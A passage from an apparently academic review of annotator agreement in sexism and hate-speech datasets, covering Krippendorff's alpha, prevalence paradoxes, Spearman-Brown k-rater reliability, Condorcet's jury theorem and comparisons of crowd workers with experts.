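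Differing thresholds alone could explain this only if they were implausibly far apart. If all workers ranked the items identically, any two of them would disagree on a share of items equal to the gap between the rates at which they label items sexist, just as the annotators with rates of 10% and 60% disagreed on 50%. The average gap between two workers would have to be 43 percentage points to produce the pilot's figures and, if the training items resembled the test items, about 48 points to produce the main study's. With an overall rate of 43%, the largest possible average gap is about 49 points, which requires every worker to call either everything or nothing sexist without judging the individual texts.

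Much of the disagreement must therefore be about which texts are worse. Careless clicking may explain some of it, but would have to be very common to produce alphas this low. Suppose the careful workers were as consistent as the trained annotators of the DOM misogyny dataset, who reached 0.49, and the other labels were random at the same overall rate. Alpha would then be 0.49 times the square of the share of labels from careful workers. Random labels would have to make up about 53% of the pilot's labels and 80% of the main study's.

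Alpha cannot distinguish workers who click at random from workers who sincerely apply different standards. One worker might consistently flag every gendered slur and nothing else, while another consistently flags stereotypes and ignores slurs. Their labels would still look random when compared. The usual way to tell these cases apart is to have each worker label the same items again. Jiang and colleagues use the heading "Intra-Annotator Agreement", which normally refers to such repeats, but the figures under it compare different workers.

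The individual labels, which Jiang and colleagues have put online, would allow some checks that the summary figures don't. If thresholds matter, workers who flagged many items should have flagged most of the items that workers who flagged few did. If a few careless people did a large part of the work, removing their labels should raise alpha sharply. Calculating alpha separately for the two source datasets would also help, because the 0.02 covers both, and workers judged the EDOS items for sexism and the DOM items for misogyny.

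### The dispute over high agreement and low alpha

Two observers can agree on nearly everything and still get a kappa near zero. Cicchetti and Feinstein called this a paradox and proposed separate agreement figures for each answer in response. In Gwet's example, both raters call 118 of 125 cases positive and disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Fleiss' kappa is −0.03.

Gwet traces the problem to prevalence. If annotators are equally accurate on both classes and make their errors independently, prevalence changes the kappas but not the percentage agreement. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence. Their alpha is 0.81 when half the items are sexist, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are, although their accuracy is the same in all three cases. AC1 stays between 0.81 and 0.90.

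The effect also appears in real ratings. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) had eight experts rate 12 geometry problems on 14 scales. On a scale for whether a problem encourages a positive view of mathematics, the ratings were bunched together. Alpha and two versions of kappa were between 0.17 and 0.20, while a coefficient with chance agreement fixed in advance and a version of AC1 for graded scales were 0.61 and 0.71. On scales where the ratings were well spread, all five coefficients were close. Quarfoot and Levine recommend the fixed-chance coefficient and the AC1 version because they vary less with the distribution of ratings.

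Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, object to how alpha estimates chance agreement. People guess more when a task is hard, so the estimate should rise with difficulty. In Feng's tests it fell instead, and they conclude that it mostly measures skew. They also object that alpha is lower for larger samples, because its small-sample term shrinks as data accumulate. This is true, but the effect is trivial. With Meg and Owen's proportions, going from ten items to a hundred lowers alpha from 0.095 to 0.052, and after that it barely changes.

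*Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) summarises the most direct evidence against alpha, a controlled experiment from 2022. The experimenters established the true reliability of 384 coding sessions by checking the codes against a standard, then compared seven measures with it. Plain percentage agreement matched true reliability best, with a squared correlation of 0.84. The figure was 0.31 for alpha, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi (the two-person form of Fleiss' kappa), which correlated almost as strongly with the evenness of the labels as with reliability.

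According to Feng and Zhao, Krippendorff replies that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. The example with 90% agreement and an alpha of −0.05 supports this. If the two annotators had agreed on one sexist item, while each still labeled the same number of items sexist, alpha would have been 0.16. In the balanced version, one more shared item raises alpha only from 0.80 to 0.84. Krippendorff also advises that a sample should be large enough for each label to produce at least five matches by chance. With 5% of labels positive, that takes 2,000 items, since 100 items would produce an average of only 0.25 positive matches by chance. Gwet would need more than 6,000 cases instead of 125.

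If, as this defence holds, 100 skewed items provide little information about reliability, then an alpha of −0.05 on them is no evidence that the annotators are unreliable. The defence is also incomplete, because the fall from 0.81 to 0.14 for the annotators who are right 95% of the time happens in samples of any size. Feng and Zhao similarly say that the paradox persists in data that meet Krippendorff's own standard for information.

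The better defence of alpha in that case is that the labels have become worse. When 1% of items are sexist, annotators with 95% accuracy flag about 6% of items, and only one in six of those is sexist. AC1 then better describes the annotators, who are accurate, while alpha better describes the dataset, in which most "sexist" labels are wrong.

The alternative coefficients also have trouble with annotators who label texts without reading them. For the main Heriot-Watt study, the table compares the original labels with the crowd majority and with a constant "not sexist" label.

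| Labels compared | Agreement | Alpha | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, each annotator flags 50, 45 shared | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 items, each annotator flags 5, none shared | 90.0% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gwet's 125 cases | 94.4% | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Two people flag a random 5% of a large set | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Original labels and crowd majority | 70.8% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
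| Original labels and "not sexist" every time | 78.4% | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

AC1 is 0.90 for two people who flag 5% of items at random. A bored worker would guess this way on a dataset where most items are harmless, although Gwet could answer that his model assumes guessers who choose each answer half the time. Both AC1 and Randolph's kappa are also higher for the constant label than for the crowd's actual votes. Alpha is the only coefficient in the table that puts the crowd majority ahead of the constant label, and for sexism datasets this seems a stronger argument than those against alpha. A sensible report would give alpha together with the percentage agreement and the share of each label, so that readers can see whether skew contributes to a low alpha.

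The choice of coefficient makes very little difference for the crowd workers because their labels were nearly balanced. In the pilot, alpha is 0.11, Randolph's kappa is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.16. In the main study, kappa would be about 0.04 and AC1 about 0.06 if the share of "sexist" labels on the test items held for the whole set.

### Agreement figures from other sexism datasets

The form of the question can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Petrak and Krenn (2022), in *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments*, had eight people, seven of them experienced forum moderators, label 6,600 comments from an Austrian newspaper's website. Usually three people labelled each comment, on a scale from 0 for no misogyny to 4 for extreme misogyny. The same labels yield three values of alpha:

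- 0.36 if any two different numbers count as full disagreement
- 0.64 if alpha treats the numbers as ranks and penalises small differences less
- 0.60 if all the labels from 1 to 4 are merged into "misogynistic"

The published table of label pairs shows why. About 35% of pairs don't match, but in half of these both moderators saw misogyny and differed only about its severity. Nearly 60% of the mismatches are a single step apart. The moderators were fairly consistent about whether a comment was misogynistic, but much less consistent about the degree. Skew in the labels explains little of this, since a third of them were positive. Agreement on the yes/no version was 82%, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.68, not far from the alpha of 0.60.

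The agreement figures in *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) are harder to interpret. Five crowd workers judged each text's content, choosing from six answers, and its phrasing, choosing from three. Randolph's kappa was 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing. If these values cover all the possible answers, pairs of workers agreed about 68% of the time on content and 88% on phrasing. If Samory and colleagues first reduced the answers to "sexist" and "not sexist", the figures would be 81% and 91%. A footnote supports the first reading, because it reports that only 81% of texts had a majority answer on content, and five people choosing between two answers always produce a majority.

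The high agreement on phrasing may also be partly due to prevalence, since most of the tweets were civil. If, for example, 90% of the phrasing labels were "civil" and the other two answers had 5% each, 88% agreement would give an alpha of 0.35, not 0.82. The workers had also passed a test that required labeling at least four of five sentences correctly, so they were a more select group than the Heriot-Watt workers, whom the researchers chose by approval rating and number of completed tasks.

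Passos and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.788 for their Brazilian dataset, MISO-BR, and warn against comparing it with values from differently sampled data. They had deliberately enriched their sample with misogynistic texts. As a rough estimate from Gwet's model, if the same three annotators made errors at the same rate, their kappa would be about 0.42 on a stream with 5% misogynistic posts and about 0.13 on one with 1%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because many posts in an ordinary stream are too obviously harmless for anyone to mislabel.

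MISO-BR has a higher alpha than the Heriot-Watt pilot because its Brazilian annotators agreed far more often, on 89.5% of pairs compared with 56.7%. Prevalence does not explain the gap, since chance agreement was about the same in both, at 50.3% and 51%.

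## The reliability of a majority label compared with that of one annotator

An alpha of 0.02 describes the reliability of individual annotators' labels, but most people who download a dataset see only the combined labels. A combined label can be much easier to reproduce than the individual labels used to produce it.

Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of text in equal numbers. Among all possible annotators, 60% would call a text of the first kind sexist, and 40% would say the same of a text of the second kind. Two annotators would agree on 52% of texts. Chance agreement is 50%, so alpha is 0.04. The next table compares the majority labels of two separate groups.

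| Annotators in each group | Texts on which the two majority labels match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 23 | 73% |
| 101 | 96% |

Each annotator is only slightly more likely than not to give the typical answer, because personal differences also affect the label. In a large group, those differences largely cancel out because they occur in both directions, while the slight tendency towards the typical answer remains. Three annotators, as in EDOS and MuDAS, are too few for the differences to cancel out much.

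### k-rater reliability

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, complain that language researchers routinely use combined ratings but report the reliability of individual ones. They propose also reporting k-rater reliability, the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of labels when each label combines the answers of k annotators. Researchers measure it by having two separate groups label the same items, combining the answers within each group, and calculating alpha as if each group were one annotator. When k = 1, this is ordinary agreement between annotators.

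Wong and Paritosh compared the reliability of single and averaged ratings on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs used to test whether programs can judge similarity of meaning. In the original, 13 people rated each pair from 1 to 10, and later research has used only the average. Wong and Paritosh twice collected 13 new ratings per pair on Mechanical Turk. When they compared one rating per pair from each replication, alpha was 0.574, below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. When they compared the averages of 13 ratings, alpha was 0.940.

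The gain is large partly because the single ratings were already moderately reliable. An alpha of 0.574 is far above anything the Heriot-Watt workers reached, so estimating how much averaging could improve their ratings requires a formula.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910. It follows from the model that Kraemer (1979) starts from in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*. In this model, each rating is the sum of the item's characteristic value and an error. The characteristic value is the average rating that all possible annotators would give the item, and each annotator's error is independent of the others'.

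1. Let S be the variance of the characteristic values, which measures how much the items differ, and let E be the variance of the errors. A single rating has variance S + E.
2. When two annotators rate the same items, their ratings have only the characteristic values in common. The correlation between them is therefore S / (S + E). This is the reliability of one annotator, r.
3. Averaging k ratings leaves S unchanged, because the characteristic value is the same in all of them. The errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to E / k.
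4. The reliability of the average is therefore S / (S + E/k).
5. If the units are chosen so that S + E = 1, then S = r and E = 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For yes/no labels, an item's characteristic value is the share of all possible annotators who would call it sexist, and the average is the share of the group who did. Kraemer shows that the formula holds approximately for these shares after replacing r with kappa, which is practically equal to alpha here.

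Wong and Paritosh also checked the formula against their replications. They gave it only two ratings per word pair, and its predictions for groups of up to 13 stayed close to the measured values.

In the main Heriot-Watt study, r is 0.02, so S is 0.02 and E is 0.98. Averaging 23 labels per item reduces the error variance to 0.98 / 23, or 0.043, so the reliability of the average is 0.02 / 0.063, or 0.32. The table gives similar approximations for other datasets. The alpha for EDOS is the one estimated earlier from the share of unanimous items.

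| Annotators | Alpha for one annotator | Labels per item | Predicted reliability of the average | Labels per item to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heriot-Watt main study, test items | 0.02 | 23 | 0.32 | 196 |
| Heriot-Watt pilot | 0.11 | 10 | 0.55 | 33 |
| Original EDOS annotators | about 0.6 | 3 | 0.82 | 3 |
| MISO-BR | 0.79 | 3 | 0.92 | 2 |

Three labels from the trained EDOS annotators are therefore more reliable together than 23 from the crowd. The 600 training items in the main study had only about ten labels each, for which the predicted value is 0.17.

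The figure of 196 is very rough, because an alpha that rounds to 0.02 could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, which puts the number of labels needed per item between 156 and 263. Each item's labels would also have to come from different people, and Jiang and colleagues had only 43 workers. Relabelling all 1,600 items at 196 labels each would take about 314,000 labels, more than ten times as many as they collected.

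### A test with 56 people and 20 tweets

The data in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) allow a small test of the formula on abusive language. The team collected German tweets about the refugee crisis through hashtags that people can use as insults. Six of the researchers labelled the tweets, with two labelling each tweet. Their alpha was only 0.38, even though they knew the definitions in the literature.

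In an online survey, 56 internet users then judged 20 of the tweets. Each participant said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Twenty-five randomly chosen participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition and gave their own opinion.

Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and showing participants the definition did not consistently raise it. The definition did increase the share of tweets they would have banned, which averaged 32.6% among those who saw it and 17.6% among those who did not. Participants who saw the definition gave the same answer to the hate-speech and ban questions in all but 18 of 500 cases.

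Ross and colleagues also calculated the percentage of each group that called each tweet hate speech. Across the 20 tweets, the two groups' percentages had a correlation of 0.895. Individual participants disagreed a great deal, but the two groups ranked the tweets in much the same order.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts roughly this result. For an alpha of 0.18, the reliability of the average is 0.85 with 25 people and 0.87 with 31. The expected correlation between the groups is the square root of their product, or 0.86. For an alpha of 0.29, the expected correlation is 0.92. These predictions may be slightly low because everybody in a group judged all 20 tweets, so a strict participant raised the percentage for every tweet, which lowers alpha but does not change how the tweets rank.

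However, the correlation is based on only twenty tweets, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.75 to 0.96. The formula would give values in that range for any alpha between roughly 0.10 and 0.45, so the result is consistent with the formula but is not a strict test of it.

A correlation also does not measure differences in how often two groups apply a label. The group with the definition called 32.6% of tweets hate speech, and the group without it 40.3%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), but a difference of that size would be enough to change the majority label of any tweet close to an even split.

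### Votes on evenly split items

A majority label records whether more than half of the annotators called an item sexist, but discards the exact percentage. The next table shows how often a random group of annotators would label an item "sexist" by majority vote, depending on the share of the population that would call it sexist.

| Share of the population who would say "sexist" | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 23 annotators | 101 annotators |
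|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 45% of all annotators would label an item sexist, the majority label of the whole group would be "not sexist". The majority label from a random group of five annotators would be "sexist" about 41% of the time, and from a group of 23, about 31% of the time. Two groups of 23 would give the item different labels 43% of the time. Adding annotators reduces the error more slowly for this item than for one that 30% would label sexist.

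An alpha of 0.02 implies that annotators would split almost evenly on many items in the main Heriot-Watt study. In Kraemer's model, each item has a population share, which is the proportion of all potential annotators who would label it "sexist". Kappa is the variance of these shares divided by P(1 − P), where P is the overall share of "sexist" labels. With kappa at 0.02 and P at 43%, the population shares have a standard deviation of only seven percentage points. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the items have shares between 40% and 60%. Under the same assumptions, 29% of the test items would receive a "sexist" majority, close to the 31% that did.

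Wong and Paritosh knew of no formula for calculating the reliability of a binary majority vote from the reliability of single labels. Alpha alone is not enough to calculate it, because the result also depends on the percentage of annotators who would apply the label to each item. In the invented dataset, where that percentage is 40% or 60% for every text, the majority labels of 101 annotators have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92, while the Spearman-Brown prediction for their percentages is 0.81. The majority labels are more reliable than the percentages there because no text is very close to 50%. When many texts are, the majority labels are less reliable. In *How many raters?*, Kraemer (1992) asked a similar question about medicine: whether a consensus among unreliable diagnoses could improve a yes/no decision such as whether to treat a patient.

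Her 1979 paper gives a formula that approximates the loss for bell-shaped data. The formula calculates the reliability of a continuous measurement after it is split into "yes" and "no". A reliability of 0.70, for example, falls to 0.494 at best. Applied to the percentage of "sexist" votes, the formula gives the majority labels a reliability of about 0.2 in the main study, down from 0.32, and about 0.36 in the pilot, down from 0.55.

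By these estimates, two crowds of 23 would agree with each other on about two thirds of the items, with an alpha of 0.2. The actual crowd matched the original labels on 70.8% of items, with an alpha of 0.25. The original labels therefore agreed with the crowd's majority at least as well as a second crowd probably would have. Noise in the votes is enough to explain much of the mismatch, but it does not explain why the crowd labelled so many more items positive.

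Low reliability also limits how closely the majority votes can match any other set of labels. In classical measurement theory, which Kraemer builds on, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Majority votes with a reliability of 0.2 could therefore not correlate at more than about 0.45, even with perfectly reproducible labels. Their correlation with the original labels, calculated from the counts of matching and differing items, is 0.27.

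The published individual labels could replace these approximations with a direct measurement of the reliability of an 11-rater majority. One could randomly split the labels on each test item into two groups of 11, take the majority label in each group, and calculate alpha between the two sets of majority labels.

### The dispute over averaging

Ross and colleagues suggest that builders of hate-speech datasets collect several labels per tweet and average them. But they warn, citing Krippendorff's *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), that averaging does not make the original data more reliable. Alpha is meant to test whether written instructions lead different people to the same labels, and hiring more people does not make vague instructions clearer.

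Hayes and Krippendorff draw the same distinction when they reject Cronbach's alpha, an older coefficient common in questionnaire research, as a measure of agreement. They accept that it suits the reliability of an average across observers, but object that it does not show how far the observers agreed. Two groups can have nearly identical averages even when the members of each group disagree widely with one another.

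Wong and Paritosh argue that dataset users work with the combined labels, so the reliability of those labels is what matters to them. They expect some readers to be uneasy about raising reliability by adding ratings instead of improving the guidelines. They recommend publishing both ordinary agreement, which describes the labelling process, and k-rater reliability, which describes the data. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to k-rater reliability.

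Reporting both figures resolves most of the dispute, because they measure the reliability of different things. K-rater reliability is the relevant figure for an engineer who trains a model on majority labels. Alpha is the relevant figure for a platform where a single moderator applies the same definition to each post, and an alpha of 0.02 would mean that the moderator's decisions were very unreliable, however well large groups agreed with each other. Alpha also applies to a dataset in which most items have only one label, since there is nothing to average.

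The more serious problem is that the Spearman-Brown formula counts everything the annotators have in common as signal. Suppose the annotators also tend to flag texts that contain swear words, whether or not the texts are sexist, and that this adds 0.08 to the variance of the characteristic values. S rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the predicted reliability with 23 labels rises from 0.32 to 0.70. The labels are then much more reproducible, but 80% of S comes from the annotators' shared reaction to swearing.

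Krippendorff warns that when researchers choose close acquaintances as coders, or let coders discuss the instructions and settle doubtful cases by consensus, agreement rises but no longer indicates what other people would do with the same instructions. Likewise, a high k-rater reliability shows that a similar crowd would return similar labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern with language models as annotators. The models generally agreed better with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders, and a majority vote across the models also raised agreement with the humans. The paper cautions that a majority vote does not necessarily make the labels more accurate, because it can override a defensible minority reading.

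### How many annotators recent studies recommend

Research on the number of annotators has increased in 2026, mostly among people who build tests for AI models. They usually have to decide whether to divide a fixed number of labels among many items with few labels each or among few items with many. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied this tradeoff, using real datasets and simulations fitted to them to find the smallest total number of labels that reliably separates two models. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient total almost always had more than ten labels per item.

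Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and conclude that the customary three to five annotators are often too few. They make an exception for accuracy against a majority label, where adding items generally helps more than adding annotators. Most sexism datasets are closest to this case. With many items, mistakes in individual labels matter less when comparing two models, although each label remains just as unreliable.

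A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for both the small budgets and the exception. The earlier simulations treated the labels on each item as if they came from new people, but real annotators label many items, and one unusually strict person affects every item they label. The follow-up therefore resampled real annotators along with their habits. In a dataset of social media comments where the same people labelled batches of 20, this raised the smallest sufficient budget for majority-label accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500.

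One label per item was the best use of that budget, but the best number was 40 for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and 100 for D3code, a set of texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries. So labeling more items is not always better than collecting more labels per item, even when the score depends only on the majority. The main Heriot-Watt study has the same dependence in an extreme form, with only 43 workers, so a second group could differ from the first by more than the Spearman-Brown formula suggests.

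Dataset builders who want to know how opinion divides on each item need a different number of annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on random subsets of answers from a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. About ten answers per item gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in predicting how the 100 would divide. Learning which items divide people most took 20 to 50 answers per item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate how polarised opinion is, with little gain beyond that.

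Kohli expects the exact thresholds to differ in other settings, and they would have to differ for labels as noisy as those from Heriot-Watt. With 20 labels per item, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.71 for the percentage of "sexist" votes at the pilot's alpha and 0.29 at the main study's.

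## When a majority vote finds the right answer and when it does not

A majority label can be wrong even if a second crowd reproduces it. People disagree about whether questions of sexism have right answers, but if we suppose for now that every item has one, we can ask how often the majority finds it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes of larger groups are right more often than those of smaller ones (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), with accuracy approaching 100% as the group grows. This holds if every voter is right more often than not and the votes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

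If five voters are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or all five are right (34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%). If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
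|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 23 | 84% | 16% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

For sexism labels, Condorcet's first premise has to hold for sexist and non-sexist items separately. Suppose 24% of a dataset's items are sexist, as in EDOS, and each annotator labels 70% of the non-sexist items correctly but only 30% of the sexist ones. Each annotator is then right about 60% of the time overall, which seems to satisfy the premise. But a majority vote of 101 such annotators would label almost everything "not sexist", so it would be right on about 76% of items while missing almost all the sexist ones. The votes are also not independent across the dataset, because one annotator's error makes it more likely that the item is sexist and that the next annotator will get it wrong too.

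The same problem arises within each class. If irony misleads most annotators, they make the same mistakes on ironic texts, and adding more annotators does not correct the majority label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a version of the theorem for such cases, in which voters are competent on most questions but not on all. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is the share of questions on which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share on which it favours neither side.

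### 109 workers and 140 tweets

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) compared how crowd workers and experts label sexist and misogynistic hate speech. They collected 14,000 tweets connected with seven authors, journalists or activists who had agreed to take part. Two of the researchers, a woman and a man, labelled every tweet independently. A third, an expert on anti-discrimination and media law, reviewed the labels and settled conflicts. The three found 50 hateful tweets, and the team added 90 others chosen at random. The team uses the expert labels as gold labels but states that they are not equivalent to ground truth.

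The 109 workers came from Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States. Each had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rating above 95%. The team excluded nine others who failed an attention check. In phase 1, each worker labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". In phase 2, they labelled 15 different tweets as "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, each with a description and two examples. Each tweet received 8 to 12 labels.

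The upper half of the table comes from the published counts. The lower half gives estimates of how well a majority vote of nine would have done if the votes were independent and all tweets in a class were equally hard to label.

| | Phase 1, two answers | Phase 2, six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, hateful or not | 0.149 | 0.161 |
| Hateful tweets: labels that said "hate speech" | 279 of 556 (50%) | 401 of 535 (75%) |
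| Other tweets: labels that said "hate speech" | 268 of 970 (28%) | 495 of 991 (50%) |
| Accuracy of a single label | 64% | 59% |
| Nine votes: hateful tweets caught | 50% | 95% |
| Nine votes: other tweets cleared | 93% | 50% |
| Nine votes: overall accuracy | 78% | 66% |

In phase 1, majority voting would raise accuracy from 64% to about 78%, but all of the gain would come from the harmless tweets. Workers were right about the hateful ones only half the time, so the majority would still miss half of them, and even 101 votes per tweet would hardly help. In phase 2, the majority would catch nearly all the hateful tweets but wrongly flag half of the harmless ones.

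Workers identified more of the hateful tweets in phase 2, which Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute to clearer instructions and examples, but the workers' false alarm rate rose almost as much. The gap between the rates at which they flagged hateful and non-hateful tweets was 23 percentage points in phase 1 and 25 in phase 2. They had become little better at telling the classes apart and had mostly lowered their threshold for flagging a tweet. The form may have contributed, since five of its six answers meant "hate speech" and a person clicking at random would have flagged 83% of the tweets.

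The overall accuracy also depends on the share of hateful tweets in the sample. They made up 36% of the 140 tweets but only 0.36% of the original 14,000. If nine workers had voted on all 14,000 and the majority had labeled 93% of the harmless ones as harmless, it would have flagged about 25 hateful tweets and 1,000 harmless ones.

### What the workers had in common

The assumption that all tweets in a class are equally hard to label is unrealistic, and alpha gives a rough check on it. If the chance of a worker flagging a tweet as hate speech depended only on its expert class, that chance would be 50% for every hateful tweet and 28% for every other tweet, and alpha would be about 0.05. Alpha in phase 1 was 0.149, so the workers agreed partly on something that the expert label does not record.

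The severity of the hate, as the experts judged it, is probably not the explanation. In phase 1, workers flagged the five kinds of hate speech at similar rates, from 44% to 53%. They flagged tweets that the experts had classed as threats and violent abuse 22 times out of 47, although that class had only four tweets. In phase 2, 9 of their 38 labels on those tweets gave the right kind, and alpha for all six answers was 0.086.

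Nine votes are less accurate when some tweets are harder to judge than others. An alpha of 0.149 implies that the share of workers who flagged a tweet varied even among tweets the experts had labeled the same way, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points if the spread was similar in both classes. On that assumption, a majority of nine would correctly label about 85% of the harmless tweets instead of 93%, and overall accuracy would be about 73%. Even with unlimited votes, accuracy would reach only about 77%, because most workers would misjudge some of the harmless tweets and about half of the hateful ones.

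The team also interviewed nine other workers while they labelled tweets, and their answers suggest which errors voting can remove. One said his answers might depend on his mood that day. Moods differ between people, so their effects should largely cancel out in a vote. Other influences were more widely shared. Several workers looked for particular words or phrases. Several strongly valued free speech and wanted strong evidence of hatred before using the label. One had learned from earlier tasks that real hate speech should include a call to violence or something close to it. If many workers learn the same rule, a majority vote will keep the mistakes that rule causes.

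Most of the nine put the instructions ahead of their own views, mainly because a requester can refuse to pay for work that does not follow them. All nine found it hard to judge tweets without the surrounding conversation. Everyone who votes on a tweet lacks that context, so adding voters does not help.

### Which workers matched the experts

Left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70.3% of tweets in phase 1, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and those in the centre on 57.5%. These percentages partly reflect how often each group flagged tweets. Most of the tweets were harmless, so a worker who flagged nothing would have scored about 64%, and left-leaning workers flagged fewer tweets than right-leaning ones (28.9% against 41.5%). Flagging rates do not explain the whole difference, because random flagging at those rates would have scored 56% and 52%. Left-leaning workers beat those scores by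 14 points and right-leaning workers by 10. In phase 2 the margins were 17 and 9 points.

Workers who scored high on benevolent sexism flagged more tweets (a correlation of 0.48 over both phases) and matched the experts less often (−0.47). This fits Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that benevolent sexism explains why some authoritarian workers at Heriot-Watt used the label "sexist" more. Hostile sexism correlated only weakly with both measures. Men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy, though women flagged more tweets in phase 1.

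Accuracy correlated most strongly with moral integrity, a questionnaire score for wanting one's actions to match one's principles, and workers who scored higher were less accurate (−0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that workers must suppress their own values to match the experts, and that those with high moral integrity find this harder. A simpler explanation is that these workers also flagged more tweets (0.57), which lowers accuracy when most tweets are harmless.

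### The crowd pilot for EDOS

Majority voting failed more severely when Kirk and colleagues tried crowd workers for EDOS. They collected seven labels for each of 200 gold-standard texts, 57 of them sexist, from 176 workers. The majority label was right for 96% of the sexist texts and 4% of the others. This means that most workers labelled about 96% of the texts in both classes "sexist", so the majority label gave almost no information about the gold label. It was right for about 61 of the 200 texts, while labelling every text "not sexist" would have been right for 143.

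Voting probably made the result worse. If votes are independent and all texts are equally hard, a majority of seven is right 4% of the time when each voter is right about 21% of the time. Each worker would then have mislabeled most non-sexist texts, and the majority vote would have overruled most of the correct labels.

Workers clicking at random could have produced the same figures. EDOS divides sexism into four categories, and the pilot also scored workers on these. If the form offered the four categories and "not sexist", a worker choosing at random would pick some kind of sexism 80% of the time, and a majority of seven such workers would label 97% of texts sexist. The majority chose the right category for 28% of the sexist texts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. Kirk and colleagues do not describe the form, so this explanation is speculative. They also designed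 the 200 texts to be challenging, and some of the non-sexist ones may have closely resembled sexism.

The pilot result is not typical of crowd workers. In the main Heriot-Watt study, the majority called only 25% of the items originally labelled negative sexist or misogynistic. Still, a reader who saw only the 96% figure for sexist texts would have thought the pilot had succeeded.

Kirk and colleagues then recruited and trained 19 women, whose majority label was right for 96% of the 200 texts and gave the correct category for 84% of the sexist ones. The women labelled the dataset in batches over two months, with three of them labelling each text. The researchers asked them to apply detailed guidelines instead of their personal views, and revised the guidelines in response to their feedback.

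When all three annotators gave the same yes/no answer on whether an EDOS text was sexist, that answer became the gold label. When they split two to one, an expert decided instead of the majority. The experts were two of the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators.

This procedure also produces some wrong labels. Two of the researchers inspected 100 test items that all ten leading systems got wrong and concluded that the gold label was wrong for 24 of them, though they considered nine of those possible grey areas. The error rate in the whole dataset should be much lower, because these items were unusually difficult.

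### Testing annotators against gold labels

The 96% for the trained women is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had apparently been selected using the same texts. Kirk and colleagues required annotators to pass a screening task with 200 entries, which their data statement calls a gold standard set. The comparison with the crowd also used a gold standard of 200 entries. Kirk and colleagues do not explicitly say that the two sets are the same, but their descriptions make any other reading unlikely.

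If they are the same, a high score was a condition of joining the group. The score shows that the researchers found and trained people who could apply their guidelines, but it is not independent evidence that the labels are correct. Someone with a different but defensible idea of sexism might have failed the screening. The crowd workers had not passed the test or received the training, so the comparison also does not separate the effects of expertise, selection and training.

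Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe a similar problem in medicine. Researchers may be tempted to assume that a senior clinician's diagnoses are always right, which would lead them to mark junior colleagues wrong for correctly disagreeing.

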